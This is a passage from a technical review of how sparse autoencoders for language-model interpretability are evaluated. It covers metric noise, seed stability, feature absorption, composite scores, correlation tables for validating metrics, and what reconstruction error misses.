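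The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. If two SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the scores has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², and so a standard deviation of √2 σ. If σ were known, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 σ, or about 2.77σ. But the audit had to estimate it from five runs, and the estimate s could easily be too low. The t-distribution allows for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776:

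minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

In the previous section, a fully trained SAE scored 0.721 on one-latent probing, and an SAE with frozen random directions scored 0.692. Suppose that each score came from a single evaluation with the noise in the table. The minimum reliable difference would be 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so the gap of 0.029 could be due to chance. With three evaluations of each SAE, the multiplier falls to 2.776 × √(2/3), or about 2.3, and the minimum to 0.020. The same gap would then be reliable. (The paper gives a multiplier of 1.6 for three evaluations, which is too low for its own formula.)

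This threshold accounts only for noise from rerunning the evaluation, not for variation in the score from retraining the SAEs.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

To test whether the metrics can detect differences between SAEs, the audit first compared four very different ones: BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, each with an L0 of 50 and of 100. It then trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested portions of the dictionary sampled at each training step. Each variant was trained with three seeds.

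For the similar SAEs, the audit divided each metric's variance into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and movement between checkpoints. Only 7 of the 34 metrics had more than 20% of their variance between variants, a share that noise alone would exceed less than once in a thousand tries. These seven were squared error, explained variance, the cosine between activations and reconstructions, the share of latents that ever fire, two versions of the 113-dataset probing test, and one score for editing facts. Squared error and explained variance contain nearly the same information, so there are effectively fewer than seven distinct measures.

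For nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds. If the best of the four variants were random for each seed, this would happen 38% of the time, so these metrics may not distinguish the variants. Someone who trained each variant once and ran one of these metrics would still find a best variant and might publish that result.

Agreement between metrics also depended on how different the SAEs were. When the SAEs were ranked by each metric, the average correlation between pairs of rankings was +0.44 for the four very different SAEs and +0.08 for the similar ones. On the similar SAEs, the rankings from probing with one latent and probing with ten had a correlation of −0.4, although these two metrics should be nearly interchangeable. Each ranking has only four entries, so a single correlation is weak evidence, but an average near zero suggests that the choice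 of metric largely determines which of several similar SAEs looks best. This is a problem for SAE research because most proposed improvements are small.

### Why two metrics fail

Both metrics that switch latents off did not always meet the requirement that scores improve during training. Targeted probe perturbation fell for all four of the very different SAEs when N was 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of N = 10. Taken at face value, these scores would favour stopping training early.

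The artificial data gave a more direct test. The audit rewrote the tasks to refer to known features and checked whether SAEs with better directions scored higher. Targeted probe perturbation at N = 10 had a correlation of −0.03 with direction quality when the tasks involved features common enough for the SAEs to learn. As a negative control, the audit also used rarer features that the SAEs were too small to represent. The correlation for these features should have been near zero but was +0.42.

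Spurious correlation removal looked better at N = 10, with a correlation of +0.65. But it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features and their exact values, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At N = 500 the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. The metric is also sensitive to details of the classifier. In one run, increasing the number of examples per training step from 16 to 64 reduced the correlation from 0.79 to 0.54.

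The paper documents these failures but does not fully explain them. A plausible cause is that N, the number of latents switched off, is fixed in advance. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted property, so switching off ten also removes latents that have little to do with it. A worse SAE that spreads the property over ten latents suits the procedure better, because all ten are related to the property. This would also explain why larger values of N penalise good SAEs more.

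Probing did better, with a correlation of between +0.48 and +0.87 with the quality of the directions on tasks about features the SAEs could learn. But at the standard setting on the artificial data, almost every SAE exceeded 99% probing accuracy on single features, while the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore identify a poor SAE but does little to distinguish between good ones.

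### Why the most repeatable metric can still be wrong

Reconstruction error was the most repeatable metric in the audit. For the four very different SAEs, its spread between SAEs was 14.2 times its random variation between checkpoints. This ratio was at most 6.6 for metrics outside the reconstruction group. For the similar SAEs, reconstruction error ranked the four variants in the same order with all three seeds.

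We should expect this because reconstruction error is averaged over many activations, involves no language model or extra classifier, and is the quantity that training reduces. Different seeds can reach nearly the same error with different dictionaries. In the experiments with known features, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features. Repeated measurements of their explained variance would all give 71% and would not reveal the missing features.

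For every seed in the audit, reconstruction error favoured the variant that sampled one nested portion per step, while five-latent probing on 113 datasets favoured the variant that sampled two. More repetitions can't settle which variant is better, because the two metrics measure different things.

The audit shuffled a trained SAE's decoder, so each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote in another latent's direction. The probing score across 113 datasets stayed at 0.881, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both metrics depend only on when latents fire, so neither can validate an interference value computed from the latents' directions.

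### Scores based on written descriptions

Automated interpretability involves more choices than most metrics. Researchers must choose the texts, the examples to show a language model, the model that describes each latent, and the model that scores the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter by varying one at a time, using about 250 SAE latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four collections of text, five random draws of example passages, two describing models and three paraphrases of each description. They also compared three SAE designs.

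Each description received four scores. Simulation measures how well a language model can use the description to predict how strongly the latent activates. Detection measures how well the model can identify which passages activate the latent, and fuzzing measures how well it can tell whether the right words are marked within a passage. Purity measures whether the strongest activations come from passages that express the described concept.

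The intraclass correlation measures how consistently a metric distinguishes one latent from another:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

The variance within latents comes from scoring the same latent under different conditions. If the variance is 0.01 between latents and 0.03 within them, the ICC is 0.25, and most of the difference between two latents' scores is likely to be noise. van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the same latent's scores differ as much as those of different latents. They found these values, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

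| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The choice of examples and texts matters most. Even though each draw took its ten passages from the 100 that activated the latent most strongly, simulation and purity did not rank latents consistently across draws. Rewording a description mattered much less, except for fuzzing. The descriptions stayed similar in meaning across conditions, so comparing them would not have revealed this inconsistency.

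Low consistency across collections of text is partly to be expected, because a latent for computer code may well be harder to describe from Wikipedia articles. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than expected by chance.

These results are compatible with the audit's relative variation of only 0.5% for automated interpretability, because the audit averaged over 1,000 latents. If a single latent's score had a standard deviation of 0.13, the average of 1,000 independent scores would have a standard deviation of 0.13 / √1000, or about 0.004, which is the value in the audit. An SAE's average score can therefore be repeatable even when nobody can reliably say which of its latents are the most interpretable.

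Averaging also limits the main finding of van der Ben and colleagues, that these choices account for more variance than SAE design does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. But much of the noise from draws should cancel in an average over hundreds of latents. The effect of changing the text doesn't cancel in the same way. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text, so two papers that used different texts could report different averages for the same SAE. The experiment used the same scoring model throughout, so it probably missed some of the variation.

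This dependence on method also occurs outside SAEs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that measurement choices are part of the evidence for any claim about a network's mechanism, and point to similar problems with methods that edit activations.

### Retraining the SAE

A perfectly repeatable evaluation doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity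 of at least 0.7.

Only 30% of latents were shared across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in one with about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no partner in the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to describe on average than shared ones, but some had very good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who finds such a latent has learned something about the activations, but can't assume that it is a basic unit of the network or that another SAE would contain it.

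Larger dictionaries and higher values of L0 reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. More data also makes dictionaries more consistent, but reconstruction can approach its final level long before the dictionary stabilizes. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, but only 2% of latents matched under the same strict rule. At 50 million, 29% matched.

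The size of the dictionary also changes what the latents represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace latents that behaved similarly, but others improved the smaller SAE's performance by adding information it had missed. They also trained an SAE on the decoder directions of an existing SAE, whose latents often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. No dictionary size therefore gives the natural number of features to count.

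### Should consistency be a requirement?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure consistency across training runs. If latents recur, people can reuse one another's descriptions instead of starting again with each new SAE. Their metric is the average cosine over the best one-to-one pairs, as in SynthSAEBench, but it ignores the sign and compares two trained dictionaries instead of comparing one dictionary with the true features. In an artificial test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, consistency closely tracked the match with the true features, and TopK reached a match of 0.97 compared with 0.63 for a standard ReLU SAE. On language model activations, TopK reached a consistency of about 0.80. Song and colleagues conclude that the right design can largely solve the problem of inconsistency between runs.

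Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking in GPT-2, where ReLU SAEs overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones. The two metrics differ, since the average cosine can be 0.80 even if many latents fall below the 0.7 cutoff. The theoretical argument for TopK also assumes near-perfect reconstruction and a suitably sparse dictionary. The artificial test gave the SAE the correct number of features and L0, both of which are unknown for a language model.

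Consistency is a minimum requirement, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues, but it is not enough for validity. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally gives the same answer every time. But it can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it would miss superposition. An SAE with the wrong L0 might likewise converge on the same mixed-up latents from every starting point.

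### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which latents disappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

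The unstable latents had little effect individually. Switching off four times as many of them as stable latents still did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable latents also fired less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

These latents did not recur individually, but the subspace they spanned in one SAE closely approximated the corresponding subspace in another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 nearly every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Many different sets of latents can approximate 20 directions in a plane, and each seed produced a different set.

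This convincingly shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. The evidence that it explains GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable latents there spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is not a small region. Hu and colleagues sensibly conclude that an explanation may be reproducible at the level of a subspace even when it isn't at the level of single latents.

Stability also passed a null control that automated interpretability fails. For SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, even though many latents still had high-scoring descriptions. But stability and reconstruction can pull in opposite directions, as these results for GPT-2 show:

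| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The last two rows have the same explained variance, but one has three times the share of unstable latents. Among the TopK SAEs, raising L0 improved reconstruction but made the dictionary less reproducible. More training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion activations.

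### What this means for ψ and interference

These studies tracked individual latents, but ψ depends only on how activity is divided among them, so ψ could be steady even when the latents are not. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the average latent fired on 64/16,384 of the inputs, or 0.39%, while the average unstable latent fired on 0.18%. Unstable latents made up a tenth of the dictionary, so they accounted for less than 5% of all firings. If another seed split each unstable latent into two equal ones, ψ would rise by a factor of at most 2^0.05, or about 3.5%, by the splitting formula given earlier.

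Changing the dictionary's width could affect ψ far more than retraining at the same width. If a dictionary twice as wide split every latent into two equal parts, F would double, and the hypothetical layer's ψ would rise from 1.8 to 3.6. Retraining at the original width would not show this effect. A report of ψ from one SAE should therefore state the SAE's width, L0 and design.

Mean squared overlap is also an average, over about 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, so replacing a tenth of the latents with similar ones would barely change it. The interference between two particular latents is harder to reproduce because both must recur in another SAE. If each has a 30% chance of recurring, as in Llama 3 8B, and the two recur independently, both will recur only 9% of the time. A researcher who reports that a latent for French text interferes with one for recipes may be describing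 a pair that appears in only one training run.

Comparing a layer with ψ = 1.8 to one with ψ = 1.5 requires an estimate of how much ψ varies between retrained SAEs. If that estimate comes from five seeds and the researcher has one SAE per layer, the difference meets the 3.93 rule only if the standard deviation is below 0.3 / 3.93, or about 0.076. Even then, the difference might come from the SAEs rather than the layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 generally became more stable in deeper layers, so SAEs with identical settings may split features more in one layer than in another. Averaging over more seeds would not remove this effect.

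## Comparisons of many metrics on the same dictionaries

If three numbers leave out too much, reporting more of them can help. An extra metric is useful when it detects a difference that the others miss. But it also adds another ranking, and the rankings may put different dictionaries first.

### Eight metrics in four groups

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because researchers mostly judged new SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. That isn't enough, because an SAE with unlimited latents could keep a separate latent for every activation it will ever receive. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with an L0 of 1, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

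The researchers trained more than 200 SAEs on the same text in the same order. The set covers seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity, on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They scored these SAEs on eight metrics:

| Group | Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
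| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts where a latent fires |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Whether the latent for a general concept fires on all of its cases |
| Disentanglement | Causal editing | Whether an edit changes one fact about a city or person and spares the others |
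| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off latents removes a bias from a classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off one class's latents harms only that class's classifier |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous knowledge and little else |

For unlearning, the researchers look for latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on ordinary text, and set those latents to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy on dangerous biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.

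### Feature absorption

Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose eight texts mention mammals, and two of them are about pigs. The two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. A dictionary with one latent per feature needs two active latents for each pig text. A second dictionary can represent each pig text with just one. Its mammal latent is inactive on pig texts, and its pig latent points halfway between the two feature directions, so it covers both features.

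Both dictionaries reconstruct all eight activations perfectly. The second uses 1 latent per text where the first uses 1.25, so it scores better on a training loss that penalizes active latents, but its "mammal" latent means "mammal, except pigs". In practice the exceptions can look arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and miss the other 5% because other latents have absorbed them.

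Our three-number panel would be misleading in this case. The explained variance is 1 for both dictionaries, but the squared overlap between the two latents rises from 0 in the first dictionary to 0.5 in the second, and ψ rises from 0.82 to 0.94 if the layer has two neurons. A reader might conclude that the second dictionary comes from a more crowded layer with more interference, when both come from the same layer.

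SAEBench measures absorption with first letters. For each letter, a classifier trained on the model's activations supplies a reference direction. The researchers find the main latent for that letter (or several, if the concept has split) and check words where the classifier is right but the main latents account for less of the reference direction than the activation contains. On those words,

absorption = A / (A + M)

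where M is what the main latents contribute along the reference direction and A is what other latents contribute. If M is 1 and A is 3, the absorption is 0.75. Other words count as 0, and SAEBench reports one minus the average so that higher is better.

The default settings count all other active latents that point even slightly towards the reference direction, so chance overlap can be counted as absorption. First letters are also a rather odd sample of what a language model represents. Still, the metric detects a fault that reconstruction can't, which is the best argument for adding metrics to a panel.

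### How the rankings conflict

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovers the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Although Matryoshka is only fifth on this metric, it leads on five of the eight metrics in the usual L0 range of about 40 to 200: absorption, causal editing, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Gated recovers more loss than P-anneal but does worse on absorption. ReLU is the worst at reconstruction but has the best one-latent probing score when its L0 is above 200.

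Matryoshka's wins on five of the eight metrics are less decisive than the count suggests, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advises against using two of those five, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Shi and colleagues point out that this criticism does not undermine Matryoshka's lead on absorption and causal editing, although the audit did not test absorption. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal also disappears on the smaller Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model represents the tested concepts too weakly, which would make the metric dependent on model size.

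The metrics conflict more sharply when dictionary size changes. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design, but it made absorption clearly worse for every design except Matryoshka, where it worsened only slightly. Published SAEs with up to a million latents show the same pattern. Absorption probably worsens because a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb cases from general ones. Matryoshka resists this because its smallest nested portions need general latents that work.

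Sparsity has no single best setting either. A low L0 often helps people understand the latents, while a high L0 improves scores for reconstruction, causal editing and absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### What a composite score hides

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to merge their eight scores into one, though a single score would make a leaderboard simpler to read. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and users want different things from an SAE, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

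Suppose that dictionary A scores 0.90 on reconstruction and 0.40 on disentanglement, and dictionary B scores 0.80 and 0.60. Their weighted averages are:

| Weight on reconstruction | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher when reconstruction counts for 80%. The ranking changes when reconstruction's weight passes two thirds, and we can't determine from the dictionaries whether the weight should be above or below that. Dictionaries with different strengths can also get the same average. With equal weights, a dictionary with perfect reconstruction and a disentanglement score of 0.40 gets 0.70, the same as B, although someone who wants to switch off one concept and leave the rest alone should much prefer B.

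Putting the metrics on a common scale doesn't solve the problem, because adding a poor dictionary can reverse the order of two better ones. A common method gives the worst dictionary 0 and the best 1 on each metric. With a weight of 0.6 on reconstruction, A's total is then 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Suppose we add a poor dictionary that scores 0.50 on both metrics. It becomes the worst on reconstruction, so B's rescaled reconstruction score rises from 0 to 0.75 and its total rises to 0.85. A's total stays at 0.6, which puts it below B.

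### What are the metrics for?

Researchers could defend their choice of metrics if they knew what a dictionary was for, but Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the field never settled this. SAEs were first meant to find monosemantic latents, which respond to one concept each. That aim applies to each latent separately, so a dictionary with a single perfect latent would meet it. Researchers then added metrics for reconstruction, dead latents and disentanglement without saying what goal they jointly serve.

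Zhang and Wang propose that a dictionary should be an "atomic interpretable unit basis", a set of units in which people can express explanations of a model's decisions. Input words make poor units. If a model completes "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is", crediting the word "Socrates" leaves open whether the model used the name, its role in the argument or its capital letter. Ideally, each unit would match one concept and each concept one unit. They derive five criteria:

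- Non-redundancy: two latents don't stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a latent.
- Monosemanticity: a latent doesn't mix unrelated concepts.
- No dead units: every latent gets used.
- Sparsity: only a few latents fire on any one input.

The first four define a one-to-one match. The fifth is included because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term is clear.

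Monosemanticity is a property of one latent and redundancy is a property of a pair, whereas completeness belongs to the whole dictionary. To call a dictionary monosemantic, someone has to combine thousands of separate scores. The usual method is a plain average, which gives a latent that hardly ever fires as much weight as one that fires in every sentence. Zhang and Wang instead sort latents by dominance. On one input x, this is

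dominance of latent i = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

and they average it over inputs. It is close to the share pᵢ in the formula for ψ, so ψ already gives busy latents more weight, while mean squared overlap counts every pair of latents equally.

### Testing the busiest latents

Zhang and Wang also object to the usual yes-or-no test of descriptions. Suppose a latent fires on "Socrates" and on "Los Angeles", but only on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. In that case, a description that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score, because "does not fire" is the right answer for every token in the sample.

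In their replacement, DAME, a language model sees the description and three passages on which the latent's activity is low, medium and high, and has to put the passages in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Descriptions can have at most 15 words, so a latent with five meanings can't pass with a description that lists all five. In a check on 80 artificial features, the researchers created a wrong description for each by swapping the high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher all 80 times, while yes-or-no scoring did so at most 22 times.

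They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled 20 latents from each quarter of the dominance ranking. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The most dominant quarter scored lower than the rest in about 65% of the SAEs. The gap was widest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant for Gated or JumpReLU.

The result looks real but small. It held up with longer descriptions, with other language models, and in a comparison of latents that fire equally often. On artificial data with known concepts, where no language model is needed as a judge, 71 of 105 SAEs showed a significant deficit. The gap of 2.3 points means that a plain average slightly overstates the interpretability of most dictionaries, but not that the busiest latents are uninterpretable.

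The difference in redundancy was clearer. Zhang and Wang call two latents redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs as the average active latent.

Some of these pairs split one direction between different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the latents fired 316 and 57 times, respectively, and only 7 times together. L0 can't reveal the duplication because usually only one of the two is active, but ψ would count both.

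### Does the framework fill the gap?

The framework gives a reason for each of the usual metrics, which previously lacked one. It also implies that completeness and monosemanticity should conflict in small dictionaries, because a dictionary with fewer latents than the layer has concepts must either omit some concepts or merge them. Across 246 SAEs from SAEBench, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and automated interpretability, and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries. These correlations fit the prediction, but they could also have a simpler explanation, since the SAEs vary widely in L0, and a low L0 tends to help interpretability and hurt reconstruction.

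The framework is less successful at explaining SAEBench's other scores. Zhang and Wang expected dictionaries that were both non-redundant and monosemantic to score well on causal editing. Among the smallest dictionaries, a combined measure of those two properties correlated at −0.45 with causal editing, while loss recovered correlated at +0.98. Their explanation, that an SAE can't be used to edit a concept it hasn't captured, is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the result.

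The larger difficulty is that the criteria are still hard to measure. Completeness means that every concept has a latent, but nobody has a list of all the concepts, so Zhang and Wang use squared reconstruction error as a proxy. The tests with known features showed that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well and still miss most of the features. Zhang and Wang also concede that even when a description predicts a latent's activity, the latent may represent more than one concept.

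A one-to-one match also needs a fixed list of concepts at a fixed level of detail. If one researcher's list stops at "pig" and another's includes "piglet", the same dictionary can be complete by the first list but not the second. Zhang and Wang ask researchers to state their level of detail, which makes the disagreement visible but doesn't resolve it.

The criteria also have no weights, so they can't be used to choose between dictionaries A and B. Zhang and Wang rank their own SAEs overall by combining sparsity, dead latents and squared error. That ranking leaves out monosemanticity and redundancy, where they found the problems that other metrics had missed.

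### Testing metrics with a correlation table

In 1959, psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to study what metrics measure without agreeing on their purpose. They measured each of several properties with each of several methods and put all the correlations in one table. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a paper on ergonomics, lists the rules for reading this table. Each measure should agree best with a repetition of itself. Measures of the same property by different methods should agree more than measures of different properties do, even when the latter share a method.

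Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this idea to 56 benchmarks for language models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and ran 53 models on them. After dropping eight benchmarks that were saturated or sensitive to answer formats, they ranked the models on each remaining benchmark and correlated the rankings.

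Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated across the two groups about as strongly as within each group. The two labels therefore lack discriminant validity, because they don't pick out distinguishable abilities. In contrast, many safety benchmarks, such as those for bias or refusal, correlated weakly with others of the same name, and some of the correlations were negative.

The similarity between benchmarks also depended on how they were scored. In a regression on pairs of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers defined format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, its coefficient was 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

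They then checked whether particular benchmarks had the wrong label. For each one, they took its average absolute correlation with benchmarks for a rival concept and subtracted its average absolute correlation with benchmarks for its own. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, the difference was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning.

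A low correlation doesn't always mean a bad measure. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Safety may also combine properties that need not correlate. High correlations are ambiguous too, because a generally better model tends to do better at everything, and the study did not remove this effect.

### A table for the panel

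To build such a table for superposition, interference and reconstruction, we would need at least two methods for each. One method could take all three numbers from an SAE. The other could use labelled concepts, with the number of concepts per direction in use, the overlap between the directions of their classifiers, and the variance that those directions explain. Someone would then compute all six measures on many layers. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

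| | Superposition, SAE | Interference, SAE | Reconstruction, SAE | Superposition, labels | Interference, labels | Reconstruction, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, SAE | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Interference, SAE | 0.60 | (0.92) | | | | |
| Reconstruction, SAE | 0.55 | 0.50 | (0.98) | | | |
| Superposition, labels | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| Interference, labels | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0.88) | |
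| Reconstruction, labels | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.95) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and all are high. For an SAE, reliability should be measured by retraining it. The two measures of superposition correlate at 0.35, but the SAE's superposition score correlates more strongly with its scores for interference (0.60) and reconstruction (0.55). Superposition and interference both fail this comparison, and only reconstruction passes. In this imaginary case, the SAE's superposition and interference scores would reflect the SAE more than the layer.

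Some correlation between superposition and interference would be legitimate, because packing more features into a layer forces more overlap. In 512 dimensions, going from 1.2 to 2 features per dimension triples the lowest possible mean squared overlap. A fair test needs cases where the two don't rise together, which researchers can create in toy models. It also needs many layers, because with only 12 independent layers, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with true values from about −0.28 to 0.77.

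No published table appears to report these three properties for each of two methods. Bereska and colleagues tested ψ on toy models, which would fill one cell. Other work compares metrics in pairs. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) proposes a score based on how nearly perpendicular the latents are, and finds that it ranks SAEs differently from squared error. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares scores for interpretability and steering (using latents to change a model's output). It finds a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30, so the two scores agree on which of two SAEs is better roughly 65% of the time.

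The correlations that Zhang and Wang computed on SAEBench come closest to a full table. Causal editing had a rank correlation of +0.97 with loss recovered, although the two are in different SAEBench categories. The editing procedure may explain part of this correlation. Karvonen and colleagues add the SAE's reconstruction error back after most edits but not for causal editing, so a poor reconstruction directly lowers the causal editing score. L0 probably contributes too, since both scores rise with it. A better table would compare SAEs with the same L0.

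Correlations among the SAEBench dictionaries can show whether metrics agree about SAE quality, but not whether ψ measures superposition, which is the question our panel raises. The dictionaries come from only two layers, and the amount of superposition in a layer is the same whichever SAE someone trains on it, so any variation in ψ among SAEs for one layer comes from the SAEs. Testing whether ψ tracks superposition requires layers or toy models that differ in superposition.

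## Studies of what the reconstruction leaves out

The residual is the part of each activation that a dictionary does not reconstruct, and it is the most direct evidence of what a panel misses. In our hypothetical panel, the residual holds 15% of the variance. Researchers have studied how large the residual is, whether anything predicts it, and how removing it affects a network's output.

### Why 85% of the variance is not 85% of the features

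Explained variance weights each feature by its frequency and squared strength, so a dictionary can miss most rare features without losing much explained variance, as Korznikov and colleagues found with synthetic data. Large language models show signs of the same problem. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and these explained at least 65% of the variance. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. The similarity of the two percentages is a coincidence. Claude could also name many individual streets, and the SAE probably had latents for a much smaller share of those.

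Explained variance also weights some inputs far more than others. A few tokens have activation vectors 10 to 100 times longer than the rest, and because the error is squared, a token whose vector is 100 times longer can count as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error, although they were fewer than one in a thousand. Two papers could therefore report very different values for the same SAE if only one excluded these tokens.

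The reconstruction score also depends on the formula. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* measures the share of the activations' squared length that the SAE recovers, without first subtracting the average activation. If the average has a squared length of 9 and the variance around it is 1, an SAE that always returns the average scores 0 by the usual formula and 0.9 by this one.

Even a residual of zero can be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations that all lie along one direction. Two latents pointing 80 degrees to either side of that direction can reconstruct the activations perfectly, because the latents' perpendicular components cancel. Switching off both latents gives a squared error equal to the activation's squared length. Switching off only one gives a squared error more than eight times as large, because the remaining latent's perpendicular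 component is no longer cancelled.

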